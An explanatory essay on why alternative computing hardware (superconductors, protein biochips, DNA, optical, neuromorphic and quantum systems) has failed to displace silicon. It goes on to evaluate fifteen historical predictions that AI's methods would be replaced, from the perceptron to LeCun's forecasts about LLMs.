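Since the 1950s, engineers have hoped to overtake silicon chips with superconductors, proteins, DNA, light, brain-like circuits and quantum systems. None of these has displaced silicon from general computing, and living neurons must also compete with chips that keep improving. AI developers did make one large-scale change of hardware, from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, but those are silicon too.

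### Superconducting computers

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold. In the 1950s, engineers used this effect to build a switch called the cryotron, and several American companies hoped to make computers from it. General Electric and most of its competitors gave up in the early 1960s. Physics Today's *Between research and development* (2016) quotes a participant who foresaw the cryotron's end once he understood the silicon integrated circuit, which "worked at room temperature" and suited mass production.

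IBM tried again in 1964 with the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Current crosses the barrier without resistance until it exceeds a certain strength, when the junction switches to a resistive state. The two states can represent 0 and 1. By 1966, IBM had a logic circuit that worked in less than a billionth of a second, according to Physics Today's *Josephson computer technology*. In 1980, Elektor's *The Josephson computer* reported that IBM was developing a machine 20 times as fast as the large computers of the day. IBM's engineers also estimated that a superconducting version of one of its mainframes would run 14 times as fast on less than 1% of the power.

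In 1983, IBM ended its project to build a computer from superconducting Josephson junctions because improvements in semiconductors had shrunk the expected advantage and the fast memory chips had proved hard to make. Japanese laboratories continued the work. Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu had built a simple processor 25 times as fast as its silicon counterparts, and later that a government laboratory had built a complete four-chip computer. The junctions were now made of niobium, which Hasuo (1992), in *Toward the Realization of a Josephson Computer*, described as stable and reproducible, so unreliable parts were no longer the obstacle. In the late 1990s, an American project planned to use superconductors to reach a quadrillion calculations a second. It ended in 2000, and a supercomputer built from ordinary chips reached that speed in 2008.

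Josephson junctions did succeed in uses for which there was no comparable silicon device. They detect the brain's faint magnetic fields, and IBM and Google use the junctions to build quantum computers.

### Biochips

In the early 1980s, new genetic engineering techniques led some scientists to propose circuits made from proteins. Proteins assemble themselves into precise three-dimensional shapes, so a protein framework might hold conducting molecules in position and allow wires a single molecule wide. *Are biochips the new wave* (1982), an article in a military electronics journal, predicted that such circuits would first be used in aircraft and portable equipment.

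The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers wed to genetics* (1983) reported two forecasts. James McAlear, who ran a small research firm in Maryland, said that his method of etching circuits on proteins would make chips 100,000 times as dense as existing ones. Michael Conrad of Wayne State University estimated that a genuine biological computer was 40 to 50 years away. Nobody had yet built even a crude one. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Bioelectronics* (1984) noted that there was no biological transistor and that nobody knew how a protein structure would perform logic, store data or connect to anything else. A meeting convened by the National Science Foundation concluded that it was too early for a national programme. The Soviet Union had already started one, which ran from 1975 to 1995 and aimed to leapfrog Western computing, according to the National Academies' *Opportunities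 in Biotechnology for Future Army Applications* (2001).

Silicon itself got most of the way to McAlear's target. Intel's 80286 processor of 1982 had about 2,700 transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's H100 has about 98 million, or 36,000 times as many. Protein chips never rivalled it. The chemist Robert Birge (1995) still predicted in Scientific American that hybrids of semiconductors and biological molecules would reach the market "fairly soon". Laboratories had built prototype memories from a light-sensitive bacterial protein, but these did not become ordinary computer parts. By about 2000, as Purdue News shows, "biochip" had come to mean a chip that carries DNA or proteins to analyse genes or detect microbes.

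Conrad's forecast is harder to score. His estimate of 40 to 50 years corresponds to 2023 to 2033, and the CL1, which contains living neurons, has been on sale since 2025. Conrad had enzymes in mind and didn't define "genuine", so the forecast could be judged correct or still open, depending on how strictly it is read.

### Adleman's seven cities

DNA computing had a better start, because its inventor began with a working experiment. In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, Adleman (1994) took seven cities, numbered 0 to 6 and connected by one-way roads, and asked whether any route starts at city 0, ends at city 6 and visits every other city exactly once. No known method is guaranteed to answer this quickly for large maps.

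Adleman solved it with molecules:

1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 DNA letters. Each road became a strand made of the last 10 letters of the city it leaves and the first 10 of the city it enters. (Roads out of city 0 or into city 6 included that city's whole sequence.)
2. He also made the complement of each city's sequence, apart from the first and last city. DNA letters pair up, A with T and C with G, so the complement of city 3 sticks to the end of road 2→3 and the beginning of road 3→4. This holds the two roads together while an enzyme joins them.
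3. He mixed about 30 trillion copies of each road strand with the complements. In four hours at room temperature they assembled themselves into random routes.
4. He copied only the molecules that began with city 0 and ended with city 6, using the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of multiplying chosen DNA.
5. He sorted the molecules by length in a gel and kept those of 140 letters, which are seven cities long.
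6. He pulled out the molecules that contained city 1, using magnetic beads that carried its complement, then did the same for cities 2 to 5. A route of seven cities that contains all seven must visit each one once.

Some DNA remained, so the answer was yes. A person can solve the same puzzle by looking at the map, but the work took about seven days, including a full day for the beads.

Adleman's hopes rested on how many molecules react at once. He counted about 10¹⁴ joining operations in the four-hour step and thought 10²⁰ was plausible, which would be more than a thousand times faster than the supercomputers of 1994. One joule could in principle power 2 × 10¹⁹ such operations, compared with at most 10⁹ on a supercomputer. He thought it conceivable that molecules might compete with electronics on suitable problems "in the near term". But the speed applies only to the joining step. Averaged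 over seven days, 10¹⁴ operations come to about 165 million a second, roughly 6,000 times slower than the fastest machines he mentions.

### The weight of the answer

In 1995 the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated how much DNA the method would need for larger maps. The mixture has to contain at least one molecule for every candidate route, and the number of routes grows exponentially. Suppose two roads lead out of each city. There are then about 2ⁿ routes through n cities, each route takes 20n letters, and a letter weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams:

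mass ≈ 2ⁿ × 20n × 5.5 × 10⁻²² grams

| Cities | Minimum mass of DNA |
|---|---|
| 30 | Less than a billionth of a gram |
| 70 | 0.9 kilograms |
| 100 | 1.4 million tonnes |
| 150 | 40% of the mass of the Earth |

Hartmanis calculated, under his own assumptions, that solving the problem for 200 cities would take DNA weighing more than the Earth. Better laboratory technique can't remove this limit, because the method needs a separate molecule for every candidate route. Digital programs avoid it by ruling out whole groups of routes without listing them. In 2006, mathematicians used such a program to solve a closely related problem, finding the shortest tour of 85,900 points.

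Adleman's group kept improving the technique. In *Solution of a 20-Variable 3-SAT Problem on a DNA Computer*, Braich, Chelyapov and colleagues (2002) searched for the one combination of 20 yes-or-no values that met 24 conditions. They made a DNA strand for each of the 1,048,576 combinations and sent the mixture through 24 glass tubes of gel, each of which caught only the strands that met a different condition. Each tube took about four hours, so the search took around 96 hours. A desktop computer of the time could have checked every combination in about a second.

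Errors limited the size of the problems the method could solve. Braich and colleagues estimated that at least 61% of the correct strands survived each tube. They began with about 300 million copies of the right answer, so at that rate a little over 2,000 remained at the end. With 30 variables, the same amount of DNA would contain only about 280,000 copies, and about two would remain. They put the method's limit at roughly 30 variables and wrote that, without technical breakthroughs, optimism about competing with electronic computers was "not warranted".

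NASA JPL's *Using Nature's Toolbox, a DNA Computer Solves a Complex Problem* was more hopeful and said that the time a DNA computer needs grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The number of laboratory steps does grow that way, but the mass of DNA still grows exponentially.

Adleman suggested in the same article that DNA programs might one day control chemistry inside living cells, a task for which silicon is badly suited. In 2006 one of his co-authors, Paul Rothemund, invented DNA origami, a now widely used laboratory method for folding DNA into chosen shapes. According to the encyclopedia article *DNA computing*, researchers at Caltech have made a neural network from DNA that recognises simple handwritten digits, although they first calculated its weights on an ordinary computer.

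### Light, brain-like chips and quantum computers

Predictions about the other three technologies are still open, so they count as failures only if "by now" was part of the promise.

In 1990, AT&T's Bell Laboratories demonstrated a digital processor that computed with beams of light. Enthusiasts at the time hoped for optical machines a thousand times as fast as electronic ones. One difficulty is that light beams pass through each other unchanged, so one beam can switch another only with the help of some material. GESDA points out another difficulty, which is that light has a wavelength of around a micrometre, while features on silicon chips are measured in nanometres. Light instead took over long-distance communication, through optical fibres. GESDA expects optical computing hardware to become mainstream for AI within five years and to replace conventional chips in several important tasks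 within 25 years.

Brain-like chips go back to Carver Mead of Caltech. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he argued that adaptive analog circuits use far less power than digital ones and tolerate faulty parts. For these reasons, he thought they would be the technology to exploit chips as large as a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras now sells wafer-sized chips, but they are digital and run deep learning. Synaptics, which Mead co-founded to work on neural-network chips, became successful by selling laptop touchpads.

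IBM announced in 2011 that its long-term goal was a brain-like system with 10 billion neurons that would run on a kilowatt. Its TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. But NorthPole, IBM's 2023 chip, runs conventional deep networks without spikes. Intel took the brain-like design further. Its Hala Point system of 2024 links 1,152 chips that imitate up to 1.15 billion neurons, over a thousand times as many as a CL1 contains.

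GESDA says neuromorphic systems still perform significantly worse than deep learning because they lack efficient training methods and shared software. It expects hardware better suited to spiking networks to reach commercial scale within five years, largely because deep learning needs more efficient chips. At that point, it expects neuromorphic programs for navigation and movement to still run only in research robots. Within ten years, it expects neuromorphic computing to dominate in robots and other machines that sense and move.

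In 2009 Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that solves certain huge systems of linear equations exponentially faster than known digital methods. Google founded a quantum AI laboratory in 2013, partly in the hope of improving machine learning. But without special memory, loading a billion ordinary numbers into a quantum computer takes about a billion steps, which can cancel out the time saved. The solution is also a quantum state, and a measurement reveals only a small part of it. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with comparable access to the data could nearly match a well-known quantum algorithm for recommending products. Quantum computers may still prove valuable for simulating molecules, but no leading AI system depends on one in 2026.

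### The change that did happen

A graphics chip (GPU) does the same calculation for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also means doing the same multiplications and additions for millions of weights, so a chip designed for video games suited this work too. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU trained some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming cards in under a week. Its error rate in that year's main image-recognition contest was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and researchers soon moved to GPUs.

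This change of hardware was quick and nearly complete, but researchers had to do very little to make it. They could buy the chip in a shop because gamers had already paid for its development. It was made in the same kind of factory as other chips, so it benefited from the same manufacturing improvements. It plugged into an ordinary computer, whose processor still did everything else. Most importantly, it ran the algorithm they already used, and they could measure the gain within days.

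### Which explanations survive the comparison

A good explanation of why other hardware failed should not apply equally to GPUs, which succeeded, so we can test the usual explanations against GPUs.

Improvements in an established technology defeat a newcomer mainly when the newcomer can't share in them. The history of superconductors suggests that silicon won because it kept improving. Josephson junctions and protein circuits needed their own factories and years of their own research, while sales of silicon chips paid for better silicon. General-purpose processors were also improving when GPUs overtook them, but GPUs were silicon chips too and benefited from the same advances.

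Error rates explain much of why DNA computing failed to replace silicon, but not why niobium junctions did. Errors also matter less for AI than for exact calculation, because neural networks tolerate rounded numbers and some noise. Analog chips or living cells should therefore be easier to sell for AI than for bookkeeping.

Slow input and output hurt DNA computing badly and threaten many quantum algorithms. GPUs also lose time waiting for data, but they do enough arithmetic on each batch to make the wait worthwhile. Any new device should therefore be judged by how much useful work it does for each piece of data that goes in and out.

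The main complaint about neuromorphic chips has been that they lack software. GPUs had the same problem until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming them directly. Before that, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia could afford to develop the software because it was already selling the chips for games. A lack of software can therefore be fixed if the hardware has another market to support it. Drug testing might be that market for living neurons. But gamers were paying for fast arithmetic, which other programs also need, while drug companies pay for cells that behave like a patient's.

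### Did better ideas lose to worse ones?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argues that an idea often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, and that researchers then mistake its success for proof that it was the best idea. Her main example is deep learning, whose essential methods existed by the end of the 1980s. General-purpose processors ran them poorly, and many researchers dropped them until GPUs became available. In 2000, neural networks would have looked like one of AI's main failures. Hooker also worries that as chips become more specialised for today's networks, trying anything different becomes more expensive.

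Olin-Ammentorp says that today's GPUs and LLMs won this lottery together, helped by the enormous amount of text people had put online. Neuromorphic chips are the most plausible example of a technology that this held back. Deep learning's popularity brings it better tools, which add to its popularity.

The argument doesn't explain every failure, however. The mass of DNA in Hartmanis's calculation doesn't depend on which ideas are in fashion. IBM, one of the richest computer companies in the world, worked on superconducting logic for almost twenty years, and work in Japan continued for years after that. Any failure can be blamed on the hardware of the time, so the claim needs separate evidence that the idea would work on better hardware. There was some evidence of this kind for neural networks in the 1990s, when they were already reading handwritten cheques.

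Hooker's argument also offers little support for computing with living neurons. A new chip can at least run existing networks, and a new algorithm can run on existing GPUs, but living neurons need new hardware and new algorithms, and both would have to succeed.

### Why the list of failures misleads

The six or so failures on this list are a biased sample because they include only challengers to silicon, which is still dominant, so they don't show that new hardware never replaces old. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in new computers within about fifteen years of their invention in 1947, which changed the physical basis of computing. Adding that case to six failures raises the success rate from 0% to 14%. People also forget successes because they stop seeming remarkable. Few would now describe the flash memory in a phone as a rival that displaced the magnetic disk.

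The failures aren't independent either, because most of these technologies competed with silicon during the same half-century, when manufacturers were regularly shrinking transistors. They are closer to one observation about silicon than to six. GESDA writes that the exponential improvement in silicon has begun to falter. If so, silicon will be easier to beat in the next half-century than the record suggests.

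A fairer sample would start from forecasts collected before the outcome was known. In a 1984 chapter, the Office of Technology Assessment expected complex biochips to take many years, and thought the main problems of biosensors, which use biological molecules to detect chemicals, would probably be solved within five to ten. Home glucose meters based on such sensors went on sale in 1987, and complex protein biochips have still not arrived. Discover's *Computers Enter the Molecular Zone* was less accurate. After a Dutch group built logic circuits from carbon nanotubes in 2001, it predicted a practical molecular computer in "a decade or two". By 2019 MIT engineers had made a working processor from over 14,000 nanotube transistors, but it was still a laboratory prototype when the two decades ended.

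## Past predictions that AI's methods would be replaced

AI researchers have changed their methods several times, but no rival technology has replaced the silicon chips they use. People who predicted new methods usually expected the change too early or backed the wrong successor. Few people outside the groups that built them foresaw deep learning, transformers or reasoning models.

Here are 15 predictions and their outcomes as of October 2026. "Open" means the deadline has not passed, and "too vague" means no event could show whether the prediction was right or wrong.

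| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, 1958 | The perceptron, an early neural network, will lead to machines that see, talk and translate speech | None | Too vague |
| Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons will probably lead nowhere | None | Wrong |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Machines built for logical reasoning will be the computers of the 1990s | 1992 | Wrong |
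| Douglas Lenat, 1984 | Hand-written rules will give computers common sense | About 1994 | Wrong |
| Drew McDermott, 1984 | The boom in rule-based "expert systems" could collapse | About 1989 | Right |
| Vladimir Vapnik, 1995 | Nobody sensible will still use the neural networks of 1995 | March 2005 | Wrong |
| Jeff Hawkins, since 2004 | AI modelled on the cortex will replace current methods | None | Too vague |
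| Geoffrey Hinton, 2017 | AI should drop its main training method and start again | None | Too vague |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | The popular press will say that the deep-learning era is over | 2020 | Right |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning will emerge | 2023 to 2027 | Open; Brooks scores it right |
| Pedro Domingos, 2019 | A different technique will dominate the 2020s | End of 2029 | Open |
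| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague |
| Aidan Gomez, about his view in 2018 | Transformers will be gone within seven years | 2025 | Wrong |
| Yann LeCun, 2023 | Other designs will replace LLMs like ChatGPT | May 2028 | Open |
| Yann LeCun, 2025 | LLMs will no longer be the core of any AI system | January 2030 | Open |

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that adjusts its own connections. A simulated version had learned in about 50 tries to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. It also reported a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. Neither prediction had a date. Phones can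 now recognise faces and translate speech, but they use networks with many layers, which Rosenblatt had no good way to train.

His perceptron had only one layer of adjustable connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on what such machines can compute. The simplest example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron unit outputs 1 when

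w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

If both inputs are 0, the output has to be 0, so the threshold θ can't be negative. Either input alone has to produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do more, but they judged the extension to many layers "sterile", an intuition they left for others to confirm or reject. Researchers and funders moved towards symbolic AI, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed to this shift. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, could train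 the inner layers.

The theorems are still correct, but Minsky and Papert were wrong to use the limits of one design to predict how well its successors would do. Critics of LLMs risk the same mistake when they base predictions about later systems on what a transformer with frozen weights can't do.

### Logic machines and expert systems

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. A rule might be:

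grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)

Given a list of parents and children, the computer finds Ann's grandchildren by trying different people as Y until both conditions hold. It can try many people at once, so the planners wanted machines with many processors. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inference steps a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines could do. They also wanted software that could translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

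The engineers reached the lower end of the speed target but did not produce the translator. In 1992, after spending about $400 million, the ministry offered the project's software to anyone who wanted it. Few people took it, because it had been written for special machines and ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. The designers had also given up the automatic backtracking that made logic programming attractive, in order to keep hundreds of processors busy. One of the project's theorem provers later solved open problems in algebra, where a few rules state everything that matters, but translation requires knowledge of how people use words, which nobody managed to write down as rules.

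Companies ran into the same difficulty with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to choose the parts for customers' computers and by the mid-1980s was reportedly saving $40 million a year. But XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules, and engineers had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a planned ten-year project to write down common sense. He estimated in 1986 that it would take 350 person-years. Three decades later, his team had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it and was still adding rules.

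At a 1984 conference panel on "the dark ages of AI", the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, five years on, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, start-ups had failed and large companies had lost interest. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many of the start-ups did fail. McDermott had offered a scenario rather than a firm forecast, and he didn't say what would come after expert systems.

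### A bet over dinner

The clearest forecast in the table came from a bet at Bell Labs. On 14 March 1995, Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of a rival method called the support vector machine, bet his colleague Larry Jackel a fancy dinner that in ten years "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Yann LeCun signed as witness.

By 2005 most machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines or other methods with firmer mathematical foundations, as Vapnik had expected. But he lost his bet because banks still used neural networks of the 1995 type to read cheques. In 2012 a larger network of the same family won the ImageNet contest, and support vector machines, Vapnik's own method, went out of fashion.

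### Hawkins and Hinton look to the brain

Jeff Hawkins has predicted for over two decades that brain-based methods will replace AI's existing ones. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that neither symbolic AI nor the neural networks of the time would produce intelligent machines, because their designers ignored how the cortex works. The software that his company Numenta built on cortical principles was used to detect anomalies in data streams, but in 2023 Numenta was also selling software that runs transformers more cheaply.

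His late 2024 essay in Fast Company Middle East, *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, repeats his prediction that brain-based AI will replace deep learning "as the central technology" of AI. He concedes that few people believe this today but expects that to change. He also expects deep learning to survive for specific tasks such as language. He gives no date and no way to measure which technology is central, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

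Hinton's call for a new start is more famous and harder to interpret. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and added, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the same conference disagreed, according to the Axios report, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*. The remark was startling from a pioneer of the field because backpropagation is what "all of deep learning is based on", as the psychologist Jon Cohen told MIT Technology Review.

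WPI, a university in Massachusetts, connected the remark to Hinton's doubts about whether the brain uses backpropagation. Hinton later told the writer Martin Ford that he had been talking about that question and had not meant that engineers should abandon the method. It is therefore safer to read the remark as advice about where to look for ideas than as a forecast.

A few weeks after the interview, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a group of units that outputs a list of numbers, u, describing one part of an image, such as the position and tilt of a nose. Each capsule uses its own description to predict the description of a larger object, such as a face:

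s_j = Σ_i c_ij · W_ij · u_i

Here W_ij converts the description of part i into a prediction about object j, and c_ij is the weight given to that prediction. If the predictions from the nose and the mouth describe the same face, the program increases their weights and repeats the calculation. If the predictions differ, the parts probably don't belong to the same face.

Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, with an error of 0.25%, and were good at separating overlapping digits. On small colour photographs their error was 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best ordinary networks. They also ran slowly on graphics chips, and few researchers use them now. Sabour and colleagues had trained them with backpropagation, so capsules would have been a new design within deep learning. The design that did take over, the transformer, had appeared as a preprint in June 2017, three months before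 Hinton's interview, and came from Google, where he worked part-time. By 2023 he had come to suspect that backpropagation learns better than the brain does.

### Counting 16,625 papers

In January 2019, MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* seemed to provide data for the view that a change was coming. A line above the article said that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". The magazine later softened this to "may come to an end".

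The journalist Karen Hao and her colleagues downloaded the abstract of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive up to 18 November 2018. They counted how often certain words appeared each year and found that words such as "logic" and "rule" gave way to words such as "data" and "performance" by the early 2000s. Mentions of neural networks overtook those of rival methods in the early 2010s. Mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in October 2015.

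None of these trends shows deep learning in decline. Neural networks were still gaining ground when the data ended, and AlphaGo itself used deep networks. The prediction rests instead on a pattern that Hao describes with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which each decade had its own dominant technique:

- neural networks in the late 1950s and the 1960s
- symbolic approaches in the 1970s
- knowledge-based systems in the 1980s
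- Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, in the 1990s
- support vector machines in the 2000s
- neural networks again in the 2010s

Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different. But Hao acknowledges that the archive's AI section only goes back to 1993, so half of the pattern comes from general knowledge of the field and not from the count. Knowledge-based systems were also symbolic, so the 1970s and 1980s look like a single period. Hao describes the 1990s and 2000s as a steady competition between several methods, so it is doubtful that any technique dominated in those decades. That leaves roughly one long symbolic period, one mixed period and two periods of neural networks, which is no basis for a ten-year rhythm.

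The decade has three years left. So far deep learning has become more dominant in the field, though a generous reader could count the transformer as a different technique and conclude that Domingos was right.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists them again. One was that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the deep-learning era was over. The stories were wrong about deep learning, but Brooks gave himself credit for predicting that they would appear. Hao's article came out in time, and Dan Robitzki of the news site Futurism wrote about attention shifting away from deep learning as if it were already happening.

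Brooks also expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts this as correct, because LLMs won general acceptance in 2023 and he had said that the key paper already existed. He admits he had "no idea it would be LLMs". However, LLMs are a form of deep learning, so the prediction, taken literally, is still unfulfilled.

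Brooks still expects today's artificial neurons to be replaced. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes his economic argument that a large model's weights need over a terabyte of memory, which is far too expensive for phones or cheap devices, so a replacement would be worth a lot of money. But he now predicts that there will be several candidates by 2036 and no clear winner. This forecast is at least testable, because a single dominant successor before 2036 would prove him wrong.

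### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Nautilus* in March 2022. He had written in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, that the method "may well be approaching a wall", as he said he had anticipated in 2012. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the *Nautilus* essay, and GPT-4 a year after it.

Most people would take the title to mean that progress was about to slow sharply, and in that sense it was wrong. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is still open, and he could argue that events support it, since many later gains came from reasoning training and tools as well as size. But "hitting" describes a present obstacle, and an argument about AGI doesn't need that word. If he had named a task that LLMs would fail in 2025, readers could now check whether he was right.

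Enthusiasts for deep learning have also predicted change too early, and Marcus begins the essay with an example. In 2016 Hinton told an audience that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Five years later, radiologists still had their jobs.

### "Nobody in their right mind"

Aidan Gomez was one of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer, and later co-founded the AI company Cohere. According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises podcasts, he said that in 2018 he would have put the chance of people still using transformers seven years later at "pretty close to zero". For a while he expected them to be replaced by state-space models, which read a text while updating a summary of fixed size and so avoid the computation that full attention requires. Researchers then found that they could build the useful parts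 of a state-space model into a transformer, which removed the reason to switch.

Gomez's remark is a recollection, not a forecast recorded in 2018, so it deserves less weight than Vapnik's bet. Still, people rarely invent past mistakes of their own. If one of the design's inventors wrongly thought it would soon be obsolete, knowing a technology well is not enough to predict how long it will last. Gomez has since said that he hopes for new architectures within five to ten years.

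LeCun's prediction is the most important one still open, because of who made it and its deadline. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he predicted in May 2023 that systems like ChatGPT would fade into obscurity within five years. The notes are weak evidence of what he said. In the university's own account, Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, only his host, Usama Fayyad, mentions five years.

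At Davos in January 2025, he gave the LLM paradigm a "shelf life" of three to five years and then said that "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", according to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. The second remark is worded almost the same as the bet he had witnessed thirty years earlier.

He made three versions of the claim, of differing strength, in the same session. The first, taken literally, was that "nobody" would use LLMs by January 2030, which a single sensible user would disprove. He immediately narrowed this to LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That is more reasonable but needs a definition of "central", because if a robot plans with a JEPA and talks with an LLM, either could qualify. He also said that systems of a completely different paradigm would exist within three to five years if his group's plan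 succeeded on schedule, so a delay in the plan would not make that version wrong.

By April 2026 he was more cautious about what the successor would achieve. Brown University quotes him as saying that within five years people might, at the very best, be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, and that getting there is almost certainly harder than researchers think. He has not withdrawn his prediction about LLMs. French Tech Journal reports that he told a Paris audience in July that the whole LLM era is a detour. If the 2023 notes are accurate, he has moved his deadline from 2028 to 2030, and each date was five years away when he gave it.

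LeCun's prediction could be tested in January 2030 by looking at the ten most widely used AI assistants. If a network trained to predict text still produces most of the answers from more than half of them, he was wrong.

### Who foresaw the changes that did happen?

Forecasters can miss a change as well as wrongly predict one, and most of them missed all of the recent changes in AI's methods.

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio deserve credit for believing in neural networks long before 2012, but they did not correctly predict when the method would succeed. Marcus's *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* quotes a television interview in which Hinton says neural networks took "like, 50 years" to work well, much longer than he expected. Other experts did not expect the breakthrough at all. Domingos told Hao that if someone had predicted in 2011 that deep learning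 would soon be on front pages, his colleagues would have asked what that person was smoking.

Transformers surprised even the pioneers. Hinton calls them the "next big surprise" in an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he had argued for years that networks should learn by predicting missing parts of their data, which is how LLMs learn. But he had worked on video, and didn't expect the method to succeed mainly with text. He also recalls that many researchers suspected recurrent networks, then the standard design for text, would not go very far. Those researchers didn't know what would replace recurrent networks.

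Reasoning models are the best evidence that changes in AI's methods can be foreseen. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Noam Brown had joined the company fourteen months earlier, in July 2023, after building programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. He wrote at the time that he wanted to make the "thinking" used in game programs work in general, and he accepted that answers might cost a thousand times as much. His description of the mechanism was specific, but he was announcing what he planned to build, and outsiders couldn't have known that his plan would work, since many similar ones fail.

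### Jumps or small steps?

How predictable these changes were depends partly on how sudden they were. Some writers on AI think big advances are jumps. Engineers created the car and the refrigerator by combining ideas from elsewhere, rather than by improving horses and cellars, and these inventions overtook the old technology. These writers likewise expect AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour.

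Machine translation fits this view. Google spent a decade refining a system that used statistics to translate phrase by phrase. Neural translation, which took off in 2014, worked in an entirely different way. Google switched to it in 2016, and its researchers reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system.

The transformer is a better example for people who believe AI advances in small steps. Researchers had used attention for translation since 2014, though as an addition to recurrent networks. Shortcuts that let signals skip layers came in 2015. The transformer's inventors combined these with several other ideas and removed the recurrent part. Error rates in predicting text had been falling steadily with more data and computing power, and they show no sudden drop when the transformer arrived. One reading of the figures is that it made them fall faster, by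 a factor of less than two. Small steps can also add up. Programmers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible cut the time fifteenfold with 21 improvements, which affected nearly every part of the model.

Separating changes in design from changes in performance resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the established method scores 50 on some test and gains 10 points a year, while a newcomer scores 20 and gains 20 a year. After three years both score 80, after which the newcomer leads. The best available score never jumps, even though the method behind it has changed completely. People switch only once a newcomer is at least slightly ahead, which is also why early cars were hardly better than horses.

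With reasoning models, by contrast, a modest change of design came with a large gain on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation. OpenAI kept the transformer and trained it to write long chains of intermediate steps. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the puzzles, and the reasoning model o3 scored 76% seven months later.

So whether scores rise steadily or jump doesn't reliably show whether the method has changed. An earlier sign would be a method that is still behind the leader but improving faster. The transformer also casts some doubt on Steven Byrnes's forecast that a brain-like algorithm will go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years. If existing methods needed eight more years to reach some level, a new method that made the same progress in one year would be eight times as fast, a speedup several times larger than the transformer's. Larger jumps have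 happened on single tasks, such as translation and ARC-AGI, but his forecast requires one across nearly all tasks.

### How far to trust the record

Six of the predictions in the table have passed their deadlines. Four were wrong, all of them about which technique people would use. The two correct ones, McDermott's and Brooks's, were about money and opinion. It seems easier to predict that people will lose faith in a method than that a better one will arrive.

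Vapnik, Hawkins, LeCun and the Fifth Generation's engineers all expected the future to belong to something they were building, whereas McDermott and Brooks weren't promoting a successor. People work on what they believe in, so the builders' confidence adds little to the fact that they chose the project. People who promote their own method can still be right, as the pioneers of deep learning were after decades of promoting theirs.

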